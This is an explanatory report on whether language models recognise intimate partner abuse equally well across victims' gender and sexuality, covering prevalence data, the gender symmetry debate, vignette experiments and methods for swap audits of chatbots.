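# Gender and sexuality bias in how language models recognise partner abuse

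## Partner abuse, who suffers it, and what recognising it asks of a chatbot

Partner abuse is physical, sexual, psychological or economic harm done by a current or former intimate partner. Researchers mostly call it intimate partner violence (IPV), though much of it is not violent in the everyday sense. An abuser may read a partner's messages, keep their bank card or decide which friends they may see. People who are abused have usually confided in friends, doctors or helplines, if anyone, and some now tell chatbots. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train these models further to act as assistants.

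Someone who asks a chatbot how to calm a jealous boyfriend may not think of the relationship as abusive, so the chatbot has to recognise any abuse from the details. Researchers have begun to test whether language models recognise abuse equally well whoever the victim is. They suspect that models miss it more often when the victim is a man, has a partner of the same sex, or is transgender, disabled or old. Testing this requires a definition of abuse and some idea of who suffers it, and specialists have argued over both for decades.

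### A pattern of control, and fights without one

Official definitions of partner abuse are broad. The World Health Organization counts any behaviour by a partner or ex-partner that causes physical, sexual or psychological harm, and *The prevalence of intimate partner violence in Australia* (Mathews, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) starts from that definition. The main US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists four types: physical violence, sexual violence, stalking and psychological aggression. Abuse can range from one episode to years of severe attacks, according to the CDC's *About Intimate Partner Violence*. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) works from the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which also includes economic abuse and controlling or coercive behaviour (ONS, *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview*, 2026). The Act covers relatives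 too, so British "domestic abuse" figures include abuse by parents, siblings and adult children.

Under definitions this wide, partner abuse can mean a single shove in a ten-year marriage or ten years of near-captivity. The American sociologist Michael Johnson proposed categories to distinguish such cases. In intimate terrorism, one partner combines violence with threats, surveillance and other tactics to dominate the other. In situational couple violence, an argument escalates and one or both partners become violent, but neither is trying to control the other's life. This violence can still injure or kill. Violent resistance means fighting back against a partner who commits intimate terrorism. The same slap could belong to any of these categories, so classifying it requires knowing the context, such as whether the person who was slapped now asks permission to go out.

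Coercive control is a continuing pattern of surveillance, isolation, rules and threats that takes away a partner's freedom. Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, trace the idea back to work from 1979, but the best-known account is *Coercive Control* (2007) by Evan Stark, who founded one of the first American shelters for battered women. Stark describes men who dictate how women dress, speak and work, and who make them keep logs of what they eat. He calls this a "liberty crime" because counting injuries misses the freedom the victim has lost. Legislators have taken up the idea, and New South Wales passed a coercive control act in 2022.

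Stark's account describes tactics that men use against women, but a tactic such as the food log doesn't depend on either partner's gender. A developer who copied the account into a chatbot's instructions would also copy the idea that abusers are men and victims are women.

### How many women and men

The fullest recent data come from Australia, where Mathews and colleagues surveyed 8,503 people aged 16 or over by telephone in 2021, asking fifteen yes-or-no questions about specific acts by a partner. Of the 7,022 who had ever had a partner, 48.4% of women and 40.4% of men reported at least one such act in their lifetime, as did 69% of people of diverse genders (those who chose neither "woman" nor "man"). This last group had only 88 respondents, and the plausible range for its figure is 55% to 83%. Only 14% of the eligible people reached completed the survey, though the researchers judged the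 resulting bias to be minor.

The newest US figures show a wider gap. Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, report that 34.0% of women and 17.0% of men had experienced sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner. The survey counts psychological aggression separately, and 30.2% of women and 22.3% of men had experienced it. The brief gives no separate figures for injury and fear, so those have to come from the 2016/17 round, reported by Leemis, Friar and colleagues (2022) in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*.

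| Lifetime experience of a partner's abuse | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any physical, sexual or psychological abuse | 48.4% | 40.4% | Mathews and colleagues, Australia, 2021 |
| All three of these types | 13.6% | 2.9% | Mathews and colleagues, Australia, 2021 |
| Severe physical violence | 18.2% | 8.6% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues, US, 2023/24 |
| Repeated harassment or threats causing fear or concern (stalking) | 12.2% | 4.2% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues, US, 2023/24 |
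| Injury | 35.3% | 21.1% | Leemis and colleagues, US, 2016/17 |
| Fear | 28.5% | 8.1% | Leemis and colleagues, US, 2016/17 |

The "injury" row for the US survey includes mental or emotional harm as well as physical harm. The stalking row is the closest measure here of repeated abuse, because it requires more than one act by the same partner, but it counts only victims who felt fear or concern for someone's safety. The Australian survey did not ask how often anything happened.

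ONS estimates that 11.5% of women and 7.6% of men in England and Wales experienced domestic abuse, including abuse by relatives, in the year to March 2026. Partners and ex-partners had abused 7.9% of all adults. The domestic abuse estimate amounts to about 2.8 million women and 1.8 million men, so almost two in five victims are men. Women make up a larger share, 71.6%, of the victims in domestic abuse crimes that the police record, but most victims never appear in those records. *The value of ONS domestic abuse statistics* (Elkin, 2025) cites a survey from the year to March 2023 in which 18.9% of recent partner-abuse victims had told the police.

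Differences by sexuality are larger than the difference between women and men. In the Australian survey, 70.2% of non-heterosexual people reported partner abuse, compared with 43.1% of heterosexual people. Truman and Morgan report yearly US rates of domestic violence per 1,000 people in *Violent Victimization by Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity, 2017–2020*: 4.2 for straight people, 10.3 for lesbian and gay people and 32.3 for bisexual people. These figures don't show who the abuser was. A bisexual woman's abusive partner may well be a man, so a high rate among bisexual women isn't evidence that women in couples with women are especially violent.

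Even large surveys also include few people from some groups. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Chen, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2023) had 27,571 respondents, of whom 249 were lesbian women and 197 were bisexual men. Only 51 were transgender, too few to analyse, although other studies estimate that transgender people's risk is well above average. In England and Wales, disabled people report domestic abuse at about twice the rate of others.

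### Do women and men abuse equally?

Another American sociologist, Murray Straus, developed the survey method behind this argument in the 1970s. People answering his Conflict Tactics Scales report which acts on a list, from pushing to using a weapon, each partner has committed. Surveys of this kind often found women about as likely as men to hit a partner, which is the claim known as gender symmetry. Straus concluded that researchers and services should take women's violence as seriously as men's.

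Surveys that count acts still sometimes find similar rates for women and men. In the 2016/17 US survey, 42.0% of women and 42.3% of men reported physical violence by a partner at some time in their lives, and a slightly higher share of men than women reported it for the preceding year. The shares reporting controlling acts were also close, at 46.2% of women and 42.8% of men. ONS (2025) found no significant difference between the sexes in physical abuse by partners and relatives combined over the previous year.

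Such counts depend heavily on the questions, though. Two surveys covered Australia at about the same time and got different results. The government's Personal Safety Survey put lifetime physical or sexual abuse at 23% of women and 7.3% of men, a ratio of about three to one. Mathews and colleagues found 36.7% and 26.5%, a ratio of less than one and a half to one. The government survey counted only partners who had lived together and only physical acts meant to cause harm, which may have excluded many of the men. In the United States, the figures for women and men were nearly equal in 2016/17 but not in 2023/24, when 22.5% of women and 13.7% of men reported physical violence. However, the CDC had changed both its sampling and some of its questions in between, and it warns against comparing the rounds.

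People who reject symmetry say that counting acts is the wrong approach because it treats a shove that annoys the same as a shove that terrifies. The effects differ by sex. Among victims in the 2016/17 survey, 60.2% of the women and 18.4% of the men had felt fear, and 33.3% of the women and 14.5% of the men had suffered cuts, major bruises or black eyes. In Australia, 11.6% of women and 3.8% of men said a partner had choked them. The gap is wider still for deaths. According to the ONS, a partner or ex-partner was the suspect in the killing of 178 women and 38 men in England and Wales over the three years to March 2024. For five of those men, the suspect was a male partner or ex-partner.

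When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) brought in new survey questions, Women's Aid, a British charity, objected that counting victims without measuring the impact on them misrepresents abuse, and that the figures failed to capture coercive control. ONS has since tried to combine prevalence and impact in "abuse scales", which sort victims into three groups by how many different abusive behaviours they have experienced and how many effects they report. Most victims were in the lowest group, and rates in the middle and top groups were significantly higher among women than men. However, except for physical abuse, the survey does not record how often a behaviour recurred, so a victim whose partner did one thing every day for years can be placed in the lowest group.

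Defenders of symmetry object that fear is self-reported, that men may be slower to admit it, and that a definition requiring fear will miss the men who don't. This is a fair objection to the stalking figures above, but it doesn't apply to the homicide figures, which don't rely on self-report. Mathews and colleagues suggest that women's violence may sometimes be retaliation, and that much of what men report may be situational couple violence rather than terrorism in Johnson's sense. Their survey could not confirm this because it didn't ask about frequency or who struck first. For the same reason, equal counts for men and women do not show that they are equally aggressive.

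The two camps even define "coercive control" differently. The US survey counts a person as having experienced it after a single item, such as a partner once destroying something important to them, while Stark uses it to mean a regime of control. We can therefore infer little about coercive control in Stark's sense from the survey's near-equal figures.

On balance, women suffer more of the abuse that injures and kills, so partner abuse is not strictly symmetrical between men and women. Men are still a large minority of victims, and some of the abuse they suffer is serious. In the United States, 8.6% of men, or about 10.5 million, report severe physical violence by a partner. Averages like these cannot establish who is doing what to whom in a particular couple.

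### Five steps from message to answer

A chatbot gets one person's account, often a short one with a question that may be misleading. Full recognition takes five steps: the model has to detect that something is wrong, name it, identify the abuser and the victim, assess the danger and respond. Each step can fail with a message like this invented one: "My girlfriend goes through my phone every night and hates me seeing my brother. On Sunday she stood in front of the door so I couldn't leave, and I pushed past her. Now she says I'm abusive. How do I get her to trust me again?"

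The user has asked for advice about trust. A model that answers only that question will suggest openness and patience, perhaps even sharing passwords, and so recommend more surveillance. To recognise the abuse, the model has to treat what the user said about the phone, the brother and the door as the main issue.

The next step is to name the behaviour. Surveillance, isolation and being stopped from leaving are together signs of coercive control. A few sentences cannot establish a continuing pattern, so a sensible answer would call the behaviour controlling and ask how long it has gone on. The term "controlling behaviour" gives users something to look up and to tell a helpline, whereas "poor communication" directs them to couples' exercises.

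The chatbot also has to work out who is abusing whom. Both people used their bodies, and the only explicit accusation of abuse is against the writer. Taken alone, the push is an assault, but after a blocked door it looks more like an attempt to get out. The girlfriend might tell it differently, and abusive partners do sometimes present themselves as the victim. The message never gives the writer's sex. A reader who pictures a man will see a man pushing a woman, and the gendered script, the learned expectation that abusers are men and victims are women, can lead that reader to decide who is the abuser before considering the details.

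Judging danger depends largely on details the message leaves out, such as whether the partner has ever choked the writer, used a weapon or made threats, and whether the writer is afraid or planning to leave. Separation does not guarantee safety. The Office for National Statistics attributes the latest rise in domestic abuse in England and Wales to abuse by ex-partners.

The response has to fit everything before it, including the fact that the girlfriend reads this phone every night and may read the chatbot's answer too. A good reply would mention this risk before listing any shelters, and would suggest only services that accept the person asking.

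An early mistake makes the later steps wrong, even if the model does them well. If it takes the writer for the abuser, it may carefully assess the danger to the girlfriend instead of the writer, and recommend a well-run programme for violent partners. A test that measures only whether the model detects abuse would miss this error, because the model would correctly report that abuse is present.

### Misses and false alarms

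A model can fail to recognise abuse (a miss) or report abuse where there is none (a false alarm). If it swaps the victim and the abuser, it makes both errors at once, because it overlooks the real victim and accuses that person of abuse.

When a chatbot misses abuse, the user goes back to the relationship with advice to be more understanding and apparent confirmation that the trouble is theirs to fix. Since so few victims go to the police, a chatbot may be one of the few places where a victim describes the abuse. A false alarm can turn an ordinary bad month into a break-up, or set a user against a partner who has done nothing abusive, and a user who knows the verdict is wrong may not come back when something serious happens. Developers cannot eliminate both errors just by adjusting how readily a model raises the subject of abuse. A model that raises it at the first sign of jealousy will miss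 few cases but raise many false alarms, and making the model more reluctant will reduce false alarms but cause it to miss more abuse.

Could a model fairly take into account that more women than men suffer abuse? Probability theory gives a partial answer. The odds that a user is a victim, after reading the message, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a message is from victims than from other people:

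odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The US lifetime figures, 34% of women and 17% of men, can serve as rough starting probabilities of abuse. If a vague message such as "we fight a lot lately" is twice as common from victims as from other people, the probability rises to about 51% for a woman and 29% for a man, and a model would have some statistical reason to respond to them differently. If a message as specific as the one about the phone and the door is fifty times as common from victims, the probabilities rise to 96% and 91%, so the writer's sex should hardly change the answer.

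Both ratios are invented, and lifetime prevalence is a poor estimate of the chance that a given user is being abused now. The calculation also assumes that searching a partner's phone every night is an equally strong sign of abuse whether a woman or a man does it, which at least one side of the symmetry dispute would not accept.

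## Why people expect a male abuser and a female victim, and how a model could learn it

Survey figures give a reader some reason to guess that the victim in a vague story is a woman. In the much more detailed gendered script, the abuser is a man who is bigger than his partner and physically violent, and the victim is a woman who is passive and afraid. In *Domestic violence and sexuality*, Donovan and Hester (2014) call this script the "public story" of domestic abuse. They studied abuse in same-sex relationships, where the story has kept many people from recognising that they were being abused.

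Feminist campaigners and scholars built the public story of a male abuser and a female victim over several decades, and governments eventually took it up, whereas most public stories come from powerful institutions. Donovan and Barnes (2019), in *Re-tangling the concept of coercive control*, accept that the story matches the evidence on who is most often abused, but argue that people who don't fit it struggle to tell their own story or be heard. These people include straight men and anyone who is gay, bisexual or transgender. They also include women whose husbands control their money but never hit them, and women who hit back or are bigger than their abusers. A model that had learned this story would therefore also fail to recognise some women as victims.

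The idea that victims are passive may be the least accurate part of the stereotype. Donovan and Hester interviewed straight women and gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and found two unspoken rules in abusive relationships: the abuser sets the terms, and the victim is responsible for everything, including the abuser's behaviour. Abusers were often the needier partner, demanding loyalty and forgiveness, so many victims felt they were the stronger one and had to manage a difficult person. Some said they hated the word "victim". A victim who feels this way may well ask a chatbot how to support a fragile partner.

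### The same story with different couples

Researchers can test for the script of a male abuser and a female victim by giving people the same vignette, a short written story, and changing only the sexes. *Perceptions of Gay, Lesbian, and Heterosexual Domestic Violence Among Undergraduates in Sweden*, by Ahmed, Aldén and Hammarstedt, reports a test from 2011. In it, 1,009 Swedish students read about a married couple who quarrel because one of them has reheated yesterday's leftovers for dinner. The researchers varied the attacker's sex, the victim's sex and the severity of the attack. In the milder version, the attacker slaps the victim twice, and the second slap knocks the victim down. In the severe version, the attacker punches and kicks the victim, hits them with a floor lamp and threatens to kill them. Students answered nine questions about the attack and each person's responsibility, which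 gave a score from 9 to 63, with higher scores meaning more concern.

| Who attacks whom | Two slaps | Severe beating |
|---|---|---|
| Husband attacks wife | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| Wife attacks wife | 50.7 | 55.9 |
| Husband attacks husband | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Wife attacks husband | 47.7 | 57.5 |

On average, a male attacker raised the score by 2.8 points and a female victim by 2.4, or about 0.4 and 0.3 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary, here 7.2 points). The severe beating scored 7.0 points higher than the slaps. The sexes of the attacker and victim mattered more in the milder story, where students scored a husband slapping his wife 7.2 points above a wife slapping her husband, a gap about as large as the one between the slaps and the beating. For the beating, the gap between the sexes fell to 3.3 points, though the scale may explain some of the fall, since a score near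 61 has little room to rise.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that prejudice against gay people would make violence in same-sex couples seem less serious. Students with more negative attitudes to gay people were less concerned about violence in every couple, but the difference was no larger for same-sex couples. In earlier experiments by Eric and Sheila Seelau, the victim's sex also affected judgements more than the couple's sexuality. But Ahmed and colleagues also cite a study in which crisis-centre staff took violence in same-sex couples less seriously, and the Swedish students were unusually tolerant.

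An American experiment, *Intimate partner violence and third-party legal mobilization*, helps separate the effect of the victim's sex from that of the attacker's. Its 803 participants, recruited online, imagined walking through a park and seeing one spouse either slap the other or punch them to the ground, then rated how likely they were to call the police. Compared with a man hitting his wife, the odds of a higher rating were about half as great (0.47) when a woman hit her wife, a quarter as great (0.26) when a man hit his husband, and a seventh as great (0.14) when a woman hit her husband. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, changing the victim's sex had about twice the effect of changing the attacker's. The couple's sexuality had almost no additional effect once the statistical model accounted for both.

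People were less willing to call the police for straight men hit by women than for gay men. The researchers saw this only when they separated the straight couples by who did the hitting. When they grouped all straight couples together, people seemed less willing to call the police for gay men. More severe violence did not close the gap, though it partly had in Sweden. Even when a wife punched her husband to the ground, the researchers' model predicted more answers of "unlikely" than "likely".

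Sorenson and Thomas (2009) surveyed the general public by telephone, which makes *Views of Intimate Partner Violence in Same- and Opposite-Sex Relationships* a useful check on studies of students and online volunteers. They called randomly chosen numbers, interviewed 3,679 adults in four languages and collected judgements on 14,734 vignettes. Respondents were less likely to think abuse was illegal, or that someone should call the police, when the victim was a straight man than when the victim was a gay man, a lesbian or a straight woman. But the type of abuse and whether the abuser displayed a weapon predicted their judgements better than anything about the couple.

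All these stories include physical violence, but much of what people tell chatbots may not. Widanaralalage, Raman and Murphy, in *The effect of victims and perpetrators' sex on intervening*, gave 381 people in a British study a story of coercive control. A colleague called Simon or Sarah has a partner who checks the colleague's phone daily, has installed a tracking app, keeps the colleague's bank card and bans short sleeves. Most people called this abusive in every version, and the differences followed no simple pattern. Men were less ready than women to see abuse when the victim was a man, but people rated a man controlling a man as more abusive than a woman controlling a woman.

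The sexes of the abuser and victim had a clearer effect on whether respondents recommended calling the police. The odds of a stronger recommendation were 1.86 times as high when the abuser was male. Among white respondents, the odds were 0.53 times as high for a male victim as for a female victim, but the 14 Black respondents leaned the other way. These figures are rough because the sample was small, young and recruited through social media. Still, the results suggest that someone can recognise abuse and give a male victim weaker advice.

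*Police Evaluations of Intimate Partner Violence in Heterosexual and Same-Sex Relationships* (Russell and Sturgeon, 2019) found something similar among 309 American police officers who were given a hypothetical incident. The type of couple made no significant difference to whom they would arrest, but officers thought some alternatives to arrest were fairer when the attacker was a gay man or a straight woman. Their ratings of the victim's injuries and their willingness to refer people to a domestic violence hotline also varied with the couple. How often and how recently officers had been trained made no difference to these answers.

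Together, the experiments suggest that the difference comes more from the sexes of the two people than from the couple's sexuality. Whether the victim's sex or the abuser's matters more seems to depend on the question and the sample. The victim's sex had the larger effect on Americans deciding whether to call the police, while the two had about equal effects in the Swedish and British results.

This expectation may partly be a reasonable guess about danger. A reader who knows only that a man slapped a woman will probably assume that he is stronger and could do more harm. *Examining Sex- and Sexuality-Based Bias in Punitive Attitudes Toward Offenders* (2024) partly supports this. In its experiment, people imagining themselves as jurors treated male and female offenders differently partly because of how dangerous, blameworthy and socially distant the offenders seemed. Strength explains the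 British story less convincingly, though, because installing a tracking app takes no strength. A guess based on averages is also a poor reason to give less help to a man whose wife has already knocked him down.

### How the script could get into a model

A language model could learn the script from its training text without any developer intending it. Even accurate text can exaggerate how much more often victims are women, because writers don't choose cases at random. In England and Wales, women outnumber men by less than two to one among victims in the official survey of domestic abuse, but by nearly five to one among people whose suspected killer was a partner or ex-partner. If a model learned about abuse mainly from reports of killings, men would make up a much smaller share of the victims in that text than in the survey. A help page written for women might not mention male victims at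 all.

How people describe each case may matter as much as the number of cases in the training data. Suppose a man writes on a forum that his wife keeps his bank card, and the replies call her "high-maintenance". A woman describes her husband doing the same thing, and the replies call it financial abuse. If both threads end up in the training data, a model could learn to call this behaviour abuse when a man does it but not when a woman does. Adding more posts by men would not fix this if the replies stayed the same.

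A model could also learn the script during post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. Developers often have people compare two answers to the same message, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. If these raters judge abuse as the people in the experiments did, they may prefer a reply with a helpline number when a woman has been slapped and a reply about better communication when a man has.

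Indirect evidence suggests that readers are unreliable judges of abuse. For *Removing Biases in Communication of Severity Assessments of Intimate Partner Violence* (2023), Sikstrom, Dahl and Claesdotter-Knutsson asked 71 heterosexual Americans to describe physical and psychological violence by a partner and rate its severity. Other people then read the descriptions and rated the severity themselves. Readers' ratings accounted for 22% of the variation in victims' ratings of physical violence, but only 6% for psychological violence. Readers also rated psychological violence as less severe than victims did.

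The same researchers trained a simple statistical model on the readers' ratings and keywords. When they applied it to the victims' own keywords, its predictions accounted for 31% of the variation for physical violence and 35% for psychological violence. So a model trained on imperfect human judgements can do better than individual raters, perhaps because their random errors cancel out. Errors that most raters share would not cancel out. The experiment did not compare male and female victims, so it can't show whether the gendered script is one of those shared errors.

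Safety training is another possible source. Developers write guidelines and example conversations for handling sensitive subjects, and they might reasonably start with violence against women, where expert advice is plentiful. But if nearly every example of partner abuse has a woman in danger from a man, the model may learn to raise the subject of abuse only in those cases. A man with a controlling girlfriend would then get ordinary relationship advice. This could happen because the training included too few cases like his, even if the model had learned nothing false about men.

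### Telling these explanations apart

All of these explanations could be true at once, and finding that a chatbot treats women and men differently would not show which are. The most obvious test is to compare a model before and after post-training, which outside researchers can do when a developer releases both versions. The earlier version may not answer questions properly, but researchers can give it a story and measure the probability it assigns to "abusive" as the next word. If that probability is lower when the victim is a man, the training text is probably responsible for at least part of the gap. If the gap appears only in the finished assistant, post-training is the more likely cause.

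That comparison can't separate the effect of human raters from that of safety examples, since both belong to post-training. To test the raters, a developer could show them a message with two replies, then change only the sexes in the message and see whether they prefer a different reply. To test the safety examples, researchers could train one copy of a model on women's cases alone and another on a balanced set, then give both copies stories about men. Running a similar experiment on the training text would cost much more, although small models might be enough for a first answer.

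The pattern of a model's mistakes is weaker evidence of where its bias came from, because raters and training text could produce the same pattern. A gap that was wide for a slap and narrow for a beating could come from raters who resemble the Swedish students, or from forum posts and news stories written by similar people.

### Tests that contain only women

People who test chatbots can also assume a male abuser and a female victim. *Empathy, bias, and data responsibility*, a 2025 study from the University of Deusto in Spain, used simulated support conversations to compare ChatGPT, a small open model called LLaMA, and AinoAid, a chatbot built for women who have suffered gender-based violence. The study found that ChatGPT was the most empathetic and that AinoAid's guidance was the most precise for the situation. None of the three raised privacy unprompted or adequately addressed how a victim's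 different disadvantages combine.

The Deusto researchers explain why they tested only women's cases. Their work belongs to IMPROVE, a European project on women's access to support, and they based the conversations on interviews with 30 women in Spain, recruited through organisations that help survivors. Yet their instructions to ChatGPT and LLaMA refer to "individuals" who have experienced gender-based violence, and one of their research questions is which gender biases appear in the answers. Because the test included no male victims, it could reveal sexist assumptions in an answer to a woman, but not whether a man would get a worse answer.

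A larger test, *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), has the same gap. The researchers wrote a message from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She refused at first, and now she wants help writing a letter that apologises and accepts all the blame. They varied his excuse and how upset he was, translated the message into nine languages and collected 3,528 replies from seven models in June 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five declined 70% of the time in English, 76% in Hebrew and 20% in Chinese.

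Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether women get equal protection whatever language they write in. They cite the estimate that about one in three women suffers partner violence, and they chose several of the languages because of how the surrounding cultures view violence against women. Keeping the couple the same also lets them attribute differences to the language, the excuse or the boyfriend's distress. These are good reasons for the design, but the researchers claim only that full protection is achievable for this kind of scenario, not that the best models recognise coercive control in general.

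Nothing in the basic English message identifies the writer as a woman. The writer mentions a boyfriend but could be a gay man. In one of the other versions, the boyfriend's worry that the writer is "too pretty" hints at a woman. Russian past-tense verbs normally show the speaker's sex, so a translator would have to choose one. Some models may therefore have received clearer information about the writer's sex in one language than in another, and the researchers did not test whether this changed the replies.

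Chinese is one of the best-represented languages in training text, so a shortage of text probably doesn't explain the low refusal rate in Chinese. The refusal rate fell most from English to Chinese in the two models developed in China, which suggests that developers' choices of data or training play a part. Models' treatment of male victims could likewise vary between developers, even if they all train on much the same web pages.

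Chang and colleagues plan to share their findings with the developers, who could then train their models on more conversations like the one in the test. That ought to help women whose boyfriends track their phones, but it is harder to predict whether it would help men whose girlfriends track theirs. Earlier research they review found that safety training carries over poorly to languages it did not cover, and the same may be true of victims it did not cover.

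## How an audit that swaps the people in a story works

A swap audit tests a language model the way the vignette experiments tested Swedish students and American police officers. Researchers take a story of partner abuse, change only who the people in it are, and compare the model's answers. If the answers differ consistently, the swap is the likely cause, since the behaviour in the story stayed the same. But it is hard to change the people without changing anything else, and models sometimes give different answers to the same question.

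### From one post to four versions

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took the stories for *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* from a Reddit forum where people ask for relationship advice. They kept only posts with exactly two people, a clear victim and abuser, and a stated gender for both, which left 475. In 228 of these, a woman described an abusive man, and in 202, a man described an abusive woman. Only 29 involved two women, and only 16 involved two men.

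Before swapping anything, researchers have to decide who the victim is and keep that role the same in every version. Prama and colleagues always treated the writer as the victim. This makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out messages in which it is unclear who is abusing whom, and messages from abusers who present themselves as victims.

A program then changed the pronouns, names, gender tags and family words such as "brother" to make four versions of each post, 1,900 in all. By convention the victim comes first, so F/M is a woman abused by a man, M/F is a man abused by a woman, and F/F and M/M are same-sex couples. Two versions would not be enough, because going from F/M to M/F changes both people's sex at once, and going from F/M to M/M changes the victim's sex but also turns a straight couple into a gay one.

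Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, a study of 11,270 quarrels from a forum where users vote on who is at fault. They reran their analysis on the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, where a swap doesn't change anyone's apparent sexuality, but studies of partner abuse have no such cases to use.

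Some details no longer make sense after a swap. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their posts with as few changes as possible, leaving bystanders as they were. If a swap made a pregnant character male, the model was to move the pregnancy, and any complaints about back pain, to the woman in the couple. If the story stopped making sense, it was to return "shift not logical". These rules are sensible for quarrels, but they can change how dangerous a violent story is. If a man shoves his pregnant wife in the original, a pregnant woman shoves her husband in the swapped version. A model that rates the second story as less dangerous isn't necessarily biased, because the person being shoved is no longer pregnant.

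Body size is also difficult to swap. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, swapped the sexes in 30 published cases of eating disorders, 28 of them about women. They deleted references to menstruation, and some heights and weights that would have been implausible for a man. In a story of abuse, "he's a foot taller than me" is evidence about danger, so deleting it removes information the model should consider, but keeping it makes some wives unusually tall after the swap. Schnepper and colleagues also cut mentions of sexual abuse and suicide attempts to comply with ChatGPT's content policy, which in an abuse audit would remove the most serious cases.

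Someone then has to read the rewritten posts to check that the swap worked. Sharma and colleagues checked 50 and found that all of them conveyed the other person's intended gender, but only 92% conveyed the writer's. A failed swap leaves the two versions more alike than they should be, which will usually make a model look fairer than it is.

### Asking and scoring

Each version of the story needs its own conversation, because a story about a violent husband may change the model's answer to a later one about a violent wife. Schnepper and colleagues switched off the chat history. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, opened a fresh chat each time they asked a model whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked ten models each version 50 times.

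Repetition matters because chatbots choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Sharma and colleagues asked for five verdicts on each version of 150 posts, and on average 90% to 99% of the verdicts matched the majority, depending on the model and version. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a further check, which compares two sets of answers from the same model under the same conditions. In a swap audit, that would mean running the same F/M stories twice and counting how many verdicts change.

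Researchers can also remove the randomness by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls it, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this. Suppose a model calls a story abusive 90% of the time with a female victim and 60% of the time with a male one. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it says "abusive" in both cases and the gap disappears. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the gap would instead grow from 10 percentage points to 100. Miller recommends asking each question several times at the normal temperature and averaging the answers.

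Prama and colleagues made scoring easy by giving the models a questionnaire. One question asked whether the post described intimate partner violence, and the researchers counted only a definite "yes", so a change from "no" to "unclear" would not affect the score. In the questionnaire, they also told the model that it was an expert in identifying abuse, gave both people's genders and called one of them "the perpetrator", none of which a real user supplies. The test measures whether a model detects abuse when asked to look for it, but gives little evidence of whether it would work out unaided who is abusing whom.

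Ordinary chatbot replies are closer to what users see but harder to score. Chang and colleagues used language models to help sort the replies in their test of phone tracking, and checked all the codes against human coding. Hiding the characters' sexes from whoever scores the replies would be wise in a swap audit, since a human or model scorer could also apply the gendered script.

An audit also needs a rule for handling refusals. In Bolzoni and Capraro's test, Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man. The researchers left the refusals blank, which is standard for missing data. But a model that refuses more often for one sex is treating the sexes differently, so an audit should count refusals separately.

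### Names or labels, real posts or invented ones

For *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) wrote 29 short disputes between spouses and gave the couples names such as Emma, Noah and Robin instead of stating their gender. They thought an explicit label might set off a model's safety training and hide how it normally behaves. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gives some support to this concern. When names replaced explicit labels, most models' decisions became less favourable, on balance, to the demographic groups in the test.

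The gender a name suggests can depend on the language. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gives the example of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French. A name can also suggest ethnicity or class, so replacing Emma with Tyrone changes more than gender.

The way an audit signals gender can reverse its result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, and signalled the user's gender by a name, an explicit label or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clear gender gaps in opposite directions. A researcher using only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues about 23% of the time, but never when that cue was a name.

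Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each separately. In messages about partners, the natural cue is often a word like "girlfriend" or "husband", which gives the partner's sex but not the writer's. An audit could show the writer's sex with "I'm a man" in one version and "she says I'm a useless husband" in another. If the results differ between the two versions, they reflect the wording of the cue as well as gender.

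Invented stories, or templates, give researchers more control than real posts. Levy and colleagues could put every pair of names in both orders, which cancels out any tendency to side with the spouse named first. But their 5,220 prompts contain only 29 disputes, each a sentence or two long. Real posts include the excuses and irrelevant detail that make abuse hard to recognise. However, they come from public websites, so a model may have been trained on the original post and its replies. This should matter less when a collection has similar numbers of male and female victims, as Prama and colleagues' does. An audit that used both kinds of story would be more convincing than one that used either alone.

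### Counting the stories that change

The simplest result is the detection rate, which Prama and colleagues call the positive-label rate:

detection rate = stories the model calls abusive ÷ all stories

Researchers calculate it separately for each type of couple. Since every story appears in every version, they can also compare the answers story by story. Call *b* the number of stories that the model calls abusive only when the victim is a woman, and *c* the number it calls abusive only when the victim is a man. With *N* stories in total:

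paired difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily have produced this difference:

McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The McNemar test uses only the pairs in which the answer changed (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*). If the swap had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction. The test statistic would then exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty.

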